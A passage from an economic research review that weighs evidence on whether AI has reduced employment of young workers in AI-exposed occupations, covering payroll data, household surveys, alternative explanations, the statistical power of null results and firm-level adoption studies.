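The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often than before in both the top and bottom quintiles, and the drop was at least as large in the top one. This fits the expectation that a firm that needs fewer clerks will first leave vacancies unfilled. Base pay changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

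The headline figures from different versions of the study are not directly comparable. Earlier versions led with declines of 13% and then 16%, both from a statistical model that removes changes affecting a whole firm. The 19% comes from the simpler comparison above. By that measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in 11 months, not six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. They also report that the model's estimates changed noticeably when they improved how they match job titles to occupations. This weakens the study, because those estimates were its best evidence against the possibility that young people in exposed jobs simply work at firms that are doing badly.

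### Does the gap exist outside ADP's customers?

ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, so the study compares them with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed quintile by about 13 points in the ADP records. The gap was only 2 points in the survey, and that estimate's margin of error includes zero.

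The two sources nearly agree on professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where ADP shows a gap of 7 points but the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster by 25 points. Some of this difference arises because the Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024 to count immigrants better. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is nearly 5 points. The decline among young office workers in white-collar industries is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

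Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government administrative records. Among 22–24-year-olds, employment in the more exposed industries had fallen 12.4% relative to less exposed ones by mid-2025. The records classify workers by industry, not occupation, so a nurse and a billing clerk at the same hospital get the same exposure score. They still provide useful support for the ADP finding because they don't depend on which employers use ADP.

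### The Canaries Dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish the main comparison every month as the Canaries Dashboard. At its launch, the sample covered 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations over the five years to April 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

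Over 41 months, those rates for young workers add up to a fall of about 12% in the exposed group and a rise of about 7% in the comparison group, which leaves the exposed group roughly 18% behind. This nearly matches the study's 19%, but the two figures are not independent because both use ADP records and almost the same method. Each month the dashboard moves its five-year window forward and keeps only firms present throughout, so its sample changes slightly between releases.

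The employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs was still widening in the summer of 2026. ADP Research reported that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June than a year earlier, the 33rd month in a row of year-on-year decline, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* puts July employment growth for workers of all ages at 0.1% in exposed jobs and 1.1% in the least exposed.

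The October 21 version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard divides young workers by sex. The last column below is the growth rate in the most exposed quintile minus the growth rate in the least exposed.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Most exposed | Least exposed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, yearly since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.8 |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | −1.8 |
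| Men, yearly since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | −5.2 |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | −4.2 |

Employment in exposed occupations is falling faster than before, but the gap between them and other occupations is widening more slowly, especially among women, because young people have begun to do worse in the least exposed jobs too. AI is unlikely to have caused this, so part of the recent weakness is probably due to a general shortage of openings for young workers. However, the least exposed quintile holds only 6.4% of the sample's workers, so one year's change in it may be partly noise.

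### Jobs where people hand work to AI

The dashboard also compares occupations by how people in them use Claude. Young workers' employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where a larger share of use is automation. The share of augmentation has no clear relation to employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an occupation one standard deviation higher in automated AI use had about 10% less employment growth among 22–25-year-olds, after controlling for augmentation and total use. With later releases of Anthropic's usage data, the figure is about 8%. The effect shrinks to almost nothing for workers over 40. They consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, because there is no obvious reason a general slump would affect occupations differently depending on whether AI is used for automation or augmentation.

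The evidence is suggestive at best, because tasks that people can delegate in one instruction tend to be standardised, and firms may already have been moving such tasks abroad or into ordinary software. The decline is also sharpest, at about 19% for the most exposed young workers, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

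### What household surveys find

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. Its first report, in 2025, measured how far the mix of occupations had shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, an article by the same researchers for Brookings, summarises the result as broad stability. It says the mix was changing at about the same pace as in the years after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then the internet were spreading through business.

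A test of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a decline that affects 4% of workers. Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) therefore compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones for the Budget Lab, weighting the less exposed occupations so that as a group they resembled the exposed ones before the change. They again found no relation between exposure and total employment. Meng and Chen re-estimated a simpler version and found that employment in exposed occupations had grown about 1% faster by early 2026, with a margin of error from roughly 5% slower to 8% faster. This is a null result, but it does not rule out considerable job loss.

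In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group (2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the same survey to study several outcomes and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations. Their conclusions were similar across five exposure measures from four research papers, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the result.

Using their own score of observed AI use, Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They judged that their method could detect a gap of about one percentage point. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data to January 2026 and found that unemployment had risen 0.2 points more in exposed occupations than in other occupations, too little to distinguish from zero.

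Unemployment is a poor measure of a hiring freeze. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but has never worked has no occupation and is left out of any comparison by exposure. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as an employed shop assistant. Both cases would show up in the payroll study as lower employment among programmers.

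Two papers from September 2026 avoid this problem by starting from graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates enter the labour market, did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped graduates by how exposed their major is to AI. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

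These results are compatible. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison averages over all majors, so including graduates in fields such as nursing and teaching would make a decline among computer science graduates look smaller. Graduates who settle for worse jobs also don't count as unemployed. The fall in earnings suggests that exposure to AI may be leaving young people with worse jobs more often than with no job.

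Johnston and Makridis (2026), using data to 2024, found that employment had grown in sectors more exposed to AI, whereas other studies have found harm or no effect.

### How much other factors explain

Occupations that score high on AI exposure tend to be office jobs that require a degree and can be done from home, so anything other than AI that hurt such jobs after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for several of these factors in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The table shows the change in employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile of occupations relative to the least exposed.

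| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The last two estimates are less than about twice their standard errors, so by the usual standard they cannot be distinguished from zero. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed occupations.

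### Interest rates and timing

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, and rates began rising eight months before ChatGPT was released.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline came too early for AI to be its main cause. Almost half of it had happened by June 2023, and job postings in exposed occupations had started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Both work for Google, which has an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is sound. In September 2023, fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so AI could hardly have stopped firms hiring a year earlier.

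Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, concede part of this. When they control for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other factors. But they argue that interest rates do not explain the rest. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is highly sensitive but hardly exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, as the table shows.

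That adjustment is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020, reflects mainly goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from old. Technology and finance firms may have reacted to the 2022 rate increases in ways it does not capture. Tucker's estimate is more useful because it quantifies the effect. It attributes up to a quarter of the 12.4% decline to monetary policy, which leaves at least nine percentage points for other causes. The gap has also kept widening in the roughly three years since rates stopped rising, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

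### Remote work

New employees learn a great deal by sitting near experienced ones, so juniors are harder to train and less attractive to hire when a team works from home. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can also do, so if employers hired fewer juniors for remote teams, the decline would resemble displacement by AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that juniors' share of new hires had fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. Their data came from job postings and professional profiles on social media. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. They also found a decline in AI-exposed jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks.

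The data on tellers and receptionists are good evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, but they don't show that it is unimportant. The two studies define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, and neither has shown that its definition is better. Fairlie and Wu add some support for Lambert and Schindler, since graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work. Remote work and AI may also work together, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

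### Pandemic hiring and earlier declines

The estimated gap hardly changes when computer occupations are left out, and is only slightly smaller without technology firms. This counts against two possible explanations. Many technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back, and a 2022 change in tax law stopped American firms from deducting software development costs immediately.

The over-hiring may have extended beyond technology, however. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom. Those 13 points had returned the two groups to their starting positions by November 2022, so a simple return to normal does not explain the other 17, which came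 later.

This reply is good but incomplete. Firms that hired too many juniors in 2021 may have needed few new ones for years, particularly as people have been leaving their jobs less often. Those juniors have since aged out of the 22–25 group but still hold their jobs. Employment in that group could therefore fall below its old level for a time even without any effect from AI.

Frank and colleagues (2026) make the broader case in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Some of the trends Tucker found may also predate ChatGPT once the estimates are adjusted. In earlier work, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines for young workers in exposed occupations or industries during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young people in these jobs evidently do badly whenever hiring is weak. The present decline, however, has continued for more than three years without a recession.

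The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which new entrants suffer most because they depend on firms creating vacancies. Exposed jobs may be hit harder because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap between exposed and less exposed jobs appears in jobs that require no degree and among workers aged 18–21. Weak hiring probably explains why young people are struggling in general, but less of why those in exposed jobs are struggling more.

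### Education

Education is the most serious alternative explanation, because accounting for it alone cuts the gap in half. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and many young graduates studied during the pandemic, when schools and universities were closed for long periods. If employers found these graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, exposed occupations would lose young workers regardless of what AI could do.

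But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Language models are best at knowledge that people learn from books and courses, so the share of graduates in an occupation may partly measure how well AI can do the occupation's work. If so, the true figure could lie anywhere between 18 points without the adjustment and 9 with it. In the sample that starts in 2021, the range is wider, from 19 points to 6.

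The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate statistically because there are few occupations to compare. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. The comparisons that are possible give mixed results. Among occupations in which over 70% of workers have degrees, those more exposed to AI did only slightly worse than the rest. Among those with fewer than 30% graduates, the gap is clear and extends to workers up to age 30. Poor schooling at universities cannot account for the gap in occupations with so few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain everything.

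Several of these explanations probably account for part of the gap, but none accounts for all of it. A reasonable reading is that factors other than AI caused most of the decline up to 2023 and that AI has contributed since 2024, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

### Scores older than agents

When GPT-4 was new, Eloundou and colleagues rated each task separately by whether a model could speed it up, with or without extra software. An agent can carry out a whole series of tasks, so a clerk whose tasks all score 0.5 may be easier to replace than one with a few tasks at 1 and the rest at 0.

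The data on observed use are more recent but have a similar limit. The Canaries study bases its main results on Anthropic's March 2025 release, which covered only the company's consumer chat products. Later releases, up to April 2026, add requests from companies' own software, and using them hardly changes the results. The data may still understate exposure in occupations that have only just begun to use agents.

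The shortfall among young workers had already reached 15% by July 2025, when responses that called a tool accounted for less than a tenth of all tokens on OpenRouter. Their share began to rise steadily only that autumn. Unless employers were holding back on hiring in anticipation of agents, agents could have caused little of the shortfall beyond the four percentage points added since July. The Canaries results are therefore mainly evidence about chatbots and coding assistants, and they provide a baseline for detecting the effect of agents.

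A score designed for agents would rate whole sequences of tasks and need regular updates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to test other measures, including one from OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*. Until one of these measures has a track record, signs that the gap is widening faster in occupations where agents are spreading, such as programming and customer service, would be more informative than the gap's overall size.

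### National unemployment and payrolls

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). These figures do not suggest mass displacement, but they could not reveal the kind of decline the payroll records show.

The monthly payroll figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from a small gain. If the whole gap among young workers in ADP's records held nationally and AI had caused all of it, the gap would amount to 0.9% of roughly 160 million payroll jobs, or about 1.4 million. That is 33,000 jobs a month since November 2022, too few to detect in any single month. Even this estimate is too high, because ADP's customers employ more people in exposed occupations than the average firm does.

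The unemployment rate would capture even less of the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, because many of them have found other work and those who have stopped looking do not count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu found that including recent graduates who want a job but are not searching for one adds nearly two percentage points to the group's unemployment rate. That wider rate had not risen significantly by the summer of 2026 either.

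National employment totals also combine the effects of AI with all other causes. Job gains in one industry can offset jobs lost to AI in another, and researchers cannot observe what American employment would have been without AI. A sharp rise in unemployment would be just as hard to interpret, because a recession would also raise it and would probably hit young workers in exposed occupations especially hard, as the recessions of 2001 and 2008 did.

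## How much job loss the null results leave possible

In July 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far (Fortune, 2026). The studies of total employment show only that researchers have not detected displacement. Whether they could have detected it depends on how precise their estimates are and how many jobs the present use of AI could plausibly have eliminated.

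### Finding no effect and ruling one out

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Suppose two studies both estimate that AI changed employment in exposed occupations by 0%, one with an interval from −1% to +1% and the other with an interval from −20% to +20%. Both are null results because their intervals include zero, but only the first rules out a loss of 5%.

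Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, argues that null results may be more informative than significant ones, particularly when datasets are large and there was little reason to expect an effect of exactly zero. The AI studies draw on large surveys, but their confidence intervals are wide because they compare only a few hundred occupations, and employment in an occupation rises and falls for many reasons.

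### What if every saved hour became a lost job?

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Meng and Chen ask how much job loss these intervals leave possible, starting from working time. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours.

The time savings come from a survey question described by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. People who used AI for their job in the past week say how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and non-users count as saving no time. These answers are approximate, as the FRED Blog notes in *Does generative AI save time at work?*

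Meng and Chen's benchmark is "full conversion," in which every hour of work saved becomes an hour of employment lost. If 50 clerks each save 2% of their time, the time saved equals one full-time job, and under full conversion the office would employ 49 clerks to do the same work.

Many employers evidently use the saved time for something other than job cuts. In a survey of small-business workers by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026), six in ten of those who finished tasks faster put the time into more and better work. The foundation belongs to a business lobby with an interest in this result, but even a much lower share would mean less than full conversion. However, a firm that reorganises its work around agents could cut more jobs than full conversion of its employees' own time savings would imply.

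### The response equation

Meng and Chen connect AI use to employment with one equation:

Δ log L(o) = −q × D × u(o)

- L(o) is employment in occupation o. The change in its logarithm is close to the percentage change when the change is small, so −0.035 means a fall of about 3.5%.
- u(o) is the occupation's exposure, for which they use Massenkoff and McCrory's score of observed AI use.
- D turns exposure into time, so that D × u(o) is the share of the occupation's working time that people spend using AI. Its value is the national share of hours spent with AI divided by average exposure.
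- q is the employment response per unit of AI time. At zero, AI use costs no jobs.

An hour spent with AI saves about 0.35 of an hour (2.2% ÷ 6.3%), so q is about 0.35 under full conversion.

### One occupation, worked through

The first test uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data on employment and wages in 686 occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2025, an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation (0.18) higher grew about 0.7% less than others in the same broad group, after an adjustment for wages. The standard error was about 0.8%, so this is a null result. The pessimistic end of the interval, converted to a full unit of exposure, is

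(0.0069 + 1.96 × 0.0076) / 0.18 ≈ 0.121

Full conversion would give 0.068 to 0.079 on the same scale. That is a low figure because the May 2025 data combine six surveys, the earliest of them from when hardly anyone used generative AI. For an occupation with an exposure of 0.5:

full conversion: 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035, a fall of about 3.5%

upper bound: 0.121 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, a fall of about 6%

If the occupation had 100,000 workers, full conversion would eliminate 3,500 jobs, while the data do not rule out a loss of 6,000. The best estimate is a loss of about 2,000 and the upper end of the interval is a gain of about 2,000, all relative to an occupation with no exposure.

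This null result depends on comparing occupations within the same broad group. Without that restriction, more exposed occupations did significantly worse, by 2.7% per standard deviation of exposure. But the same comparison gives −1.6% for 2016–2019, with an interval that just includes zero, so some of the weakness probably predates generative AI.

### The household survey

Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey to re-estimate two comparisons, one modelled on the Budget Lab's study and one on an earlier paper by Bharat Chandar of Stanford. The table gives the results per unit of AI time, which is the scale of q. On that scale, the 0.121 from the occupation data becomes 0.54 to 0.63.

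| Data | Period | Upper bound on q | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation data | May 2022 to May 2025 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.35 |
| Household survey, Budget Lab comparison | Early 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Household survey, Chandar comparison | Late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of the three comparisons rules out full conversion, because all three upper bounds are above it. In the Budget Lab comparison, full conversion would reduce employment in the occupation with an exposure of 0.5 by about 8%, and the interval extends to a fall of just under 9%. Both figures are larger than those from the occupation data, mainly because people were using AI much more by early 2026.

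### Statistical power

The power of a study is the chance that it finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. Under full conversion, where employers turn every saved hour into lost employment, the occupation data should show a fall in employment of 0.07 × 0.18 = 0.0126 per standard deviation of exposure. That is 1.7 times the standard error, and an estimate must reach 1.96 times the standard error to count as significant. The estimate would be that large only about 38% of the time, so this method would probably have missed the effect.

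The standard error would have to fall by 51–64% for the same estimate to exclude full conversion. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take four to eight times as many independent observations. The economy does not have thousands more occupations to compare.

Greater AI use would improve detection more. If use doubled and the noise stayed the same, full conversion would produce an effect 3.3 times the standard error, and the method would detect it about nine times in ten. A null result from 2027 could therefore be considerably more informative than one from 2025.

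### Weak points in the calculation

Meng and Chen chose which occupations to include, and how to map and weight them, after they knew the relevant results. They disclose this, and also that one of their conclusions changed. When they removed the 2015–2019 trend from the Budget Lab comparison and used 499 simulated resamples, the data seemed to exclude full conversion. With almost two million resamples, the upper bound was 0.38, just above the benchmark. Another reasonable set of choices could reverse a gap as small as the one between 0.39 and 0.36, so it is best treated as a tie. The gaps in the other two comparisons are wider.

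A more serious problem is the calculation's assumption that an occupation with twice the exposure spends twice the share of its time on AI. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen found that AI hours rose with exposure only 23% as steeply as this assumes, with an interval from −9% to 56%. If the same were true of detailed occupations, exposed and unexposed jobs would differ much less in AI time than assumed, and the upper bound in the Budget Lab comparison would rise to 0.39 / 0.23 ≈ 1.7, nearly five times full conversion. Meng and Chen acknowledge that group averages cannot establish the relation for detailed occupations, so the 1.7 only illustrates how sensitive the bound is to this assumption.

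Survey evidence gives further reason to doubt that exposure scores match actual AI use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers about their AI use and compared the answers with several exposure scores. The best score explained 53% of the variation in use between occupations. One of Eloundou and colleagues' scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8% did. The same score predicted 36% for computer and office machine repairers, but 75.7% used it.

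Bick and colleagues also think scores built from chat logs, such as Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate. The software that sorts conversations into tasks has the text but usually not the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose listed tasks include this one. So a lawyer's edits to a contract may count towards the exposure of editors.

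The equation also gives every occupation the same q. If AI eliminated programming jobs and created accounting jobs, the average could be close to zero while both effects were large. Work may also disappear from a different occupation than the one that uses AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. If a manager gives an agent the invoices that once went to a clerk, the clerk loses the work but the manager records the AI hours, so the equation would relate those hours to employment among managers instead of clerks.

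Finally, the same intervals are also consistent with no job loss. In the Budget Lab comparison, where employment grew slightly faster in exposed occupations, the full interval for q runs from −0.58 to 0.39, with negative values meaning job gains. For the occupation with an exposure of 0.5, that range runs from growth of about 14% to a fall of just under 9%. Values near the middle fit the data better than those near the ends. Reporting the 9% as an estimate of jobs lost to AI would be as wrong as taking the result as proof that AI has eliminated none.

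### Data that would make a null result informative

Meng and Chen call for more precise employment comparisons and for figures on AI hours for the same occupations and workers. The U.S. Census Bureau already asks a question of the second kind, about how much time AI saves people at work. According to its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of people who had used AI at work that week said it saved them one to two hours, 10% said it saved no time and 3% said it added time. But the bureau asked this in a separate household survey. The Current Population Survey, which supplies the employment figures, has no questions about AI.

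In June 2026, Goldschlag made eleven proposals for closing such gaps, mostly with surveys and records that the government already has.

| Gap | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Detailed data on firms' AI use are infrequent | Ask about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year, and run the AI supplement to the biweekly survey annually |
| No large, timely source tracks jobs by occupation | Add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators |
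| Official surveys do not count hires and layoffs due to AI | Add AI questions to the monthly survey of job openings |
| The main household survey does not cover AI | Add a supplement to the Current Population Survey |
| Exposure scores stand in for actual use | Link firms' survey answers to records of their employees |
| AI developers see only their own customers | Have developers share data with statistical agencies |
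| Developers classify use in different ways | Standardise the usage data they publish |
| New firms built around AI are hard to identify | Track AI start-ups in the Business Formation Statistics |
| Data on graduates are sparse or slow | Link more university records to the workforce indicators |
| Hiring data arrive quarterly | Add the national directory of new hires, to which employers report within 20 days |
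| Published tables cannot establish cause | Support research using confidential records of firms and workers |

Adding occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators would improve precision the most. These figures come from millions of state unemployment insurance records and appear about three quarters late. The Current Population Survey is faster but covers only a little over 65,000 households, too few to follow programmers aged 22–25, for example. Its response rates have also been falling for years, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). With occupation in the Indicators, researchers could compare each occupation across states and industries instead of relying on a single national figure.

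The government could get workers' occupations from tax returns, but it would need permission to use the returns and would have to match the records carefully. States could instead collect occupations from employers, as Washington State has begun to do, but someone would then have to coordinate and standardise the states' records.

Linking firms' answers about AI to their employees' records would address the weakness in the exposure scores, because researchers could compare clerks at firms that use AI with clerks at firms that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Asking employers to count AI-related hires and layoffs would be most useful if done soon. Goldschlag expects their answers to become less reliable the longer a firm has used AI, because AI's effect becomes harder to separate from that of other changes the firm has made.

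A supplement to the Current Population Survey could supply the missing hours by occupation, but it would need to ask about more than the time people spend using AI, because that time leaves out agents that work on their own. If an office employed fewer clerks because of such an agent, the loss would appear in an occupation that seemed to use little AI, and it would count in the comparison as evidence against displacement by AI. Epoch AI's question about tasks that people used to hand to someone else would capture some of this work.

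## Hiring at firms that adopt or are exposed to agents

Comparing firms removes several of the rival explanations that weaken comparisons between occupations. For example, two offices in the same town face the same interest rates and recruit from the same graduates, so if one adopts AI and stops hiring clerks while the other does neither, interest rates and the quality of graduates can't explain the difference.

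Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the choice may be connected to their hiring plans. A fast-growing company can afford agents and would have hired many clerks anyway, so its growth may hide jobs that AI replaced. A company that needs to cut costs may buy agents and freeze hiring in the same month, which makes the agents look responsible for the freeze. Economists call this problem selection. They usually check for it by comparing the hiring rates of adopters and other firms before adoption, but that doesn't help if a firm adopts AI because its prospects have just changed.

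Even without selection, a hiring gap between firms can overstate job losses, as can a gap between occupations. Juniors whom an adopter turns away may find work at the comparison firms, which widens the gap even though nobody is out of work.

### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator," someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. The May 2026 version of the paper draws on the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. By March 2025, 10,433 of these firms had posted such an advertisement. They were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

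Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters relative to other firms, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes any shock that affects the whole firm equally, also showed a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%.

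Several details suggest that AI played a part. At adopters, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 7% relative to less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' junior job ads. Most of the decline came from slower hiring, and juniors left adopters less often than before.

The timing of the decline is harder to explain. It began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and the comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it first advertised for an AI integrator in 2024. Some of these firms were therefore cutting junior hiring before they showed any sign of adopting AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers held back because they expected AI to take over junior work, but their data can't test this.

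They also lined firms up by the date of their first advertisement. There was no significant difference in the eight quarters before that date, a decline began about two quarters after it, and the gap reached 8% after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption had an effect, although an advertisement is only a rough guide to when a firm began using AI. In a separate test, juniors at adopters were no more sensitive than others to unexpected changes in interest rates. Heavy hiring during the pandemic remains a possible explanation, because adopters may have over-hired more than other firms in their own industry.

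### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, using survey answers that the country's statistical office linked to official records of each worker's pay, hours and occupation. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They answered the survey in late 2024, and the employment records run to December 2024.

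Early-career employment had also fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the fall. Employment, wage bills, hiring and departures changed no differently there than at other workplaces. The same was true for early-career staff, and at workplaces where employers also provided chatbots and training. For individual users, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. One reason may be that users put the time they saved into other tasks, as 85% of them said they did.

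Workers often use chatbots without encouragement, which weakens the comparison. Where employers did nothing to promote them, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers combined encouragement, tools and training, the figures were 93% and 28%. The study therefore measures the effect of extra use rather than the effect of using chatbots at all. Still, daily use was four times as common in the second group, so a large effect on hiring should have been visible.

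### Can both studies be right?

The two results are compatible because the studies measure different kinds of adoption. A Danish employer could count as an adopter by telling staff to try a chatbot, whereas the American firms were hiring people to reorganize the firms' work around AI. In the Census Bureau's data, falling employment was also associated with wider use of AI across the business, not with workers' use of it in their own tasks.

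Even if AI caused the entire American decline, adopting firms are too small a part of the economy to explain why young people in exposed occupations are doing badly. If adopters employ juniors in proportion to their size, the loss is

0.16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4% of junior jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations. The groups differ, and some firms use AI without ever advertising for an integrator, but neither point seems likely to close so large a gap.

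The Danish result also weakens the American one somewhat. Something other than employers' support for chatbots reduced early-career employment in Denmark, and the same may have happened in the United States. If it had the largest effect at large, technically ambitious firms, which are also the most likely to recruit AI specialists, it would explain some of the American gap. That gap is probably due partly to AI adoption and partly to differences between the firms that adopt AI and those that don't. Neither study provides much evidence about agents, because the data end before agents were widely used.

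### What job postings record

Firms usually advertise a job before they hire anyone, so job postings can change before payrolls do. Postings also describe what the job involves and how much experience it requires, which payroll records rarely contain.

A job posting shows that a firm intends to hire, but one advertisement may fill five posts or none, and firms also hire people without advertising. Postings can also fall while the number of staff stays the same, because firms need fewer replacements when fewer people leave. Young workers have been leaving their jobs less often.

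Differences between firms are more informative than national totals, which are especially hard to interpret. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rose by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30%, and AI was the suspected cause. Postings in exposed occupations had started falling before ChatGPT existed, so the chart alone is weak evidence that AI reduced hiring.

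### How the agentic beta works

Few companies publish how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from its share price. If investors expect agents to change a company's profits, its shares should respond when agent use grows unusually fast or slowly. For each listed company, they estimated

r = α + β × F + m × M + e

- r is the return on the company's shares in one week, above the interest on a safe investment.
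- F is that week's growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, measured in logarithms.
- M is the stock market's return that week, also above the safe rate, so m captures the company's usual tendency to move with the market.
- α is the company's average return after allowing for the other terms, and e is what remains unexplained in each week.
- β is the agentic beta.

Borri and colleagues recalculate each estimate every month using 26 weeks of data. The standard deviation of weekly token growth is about 36%. If a company's β were 0.02, its shares would return about 0.02 × 36% ≈ 0.7% more in a week when token growth was one standard deviation above average. A negative β means the shares tend to do worse in such weeks. Borri and colleagues then rescale the betas so that one unit equals one standard deviation across companies.

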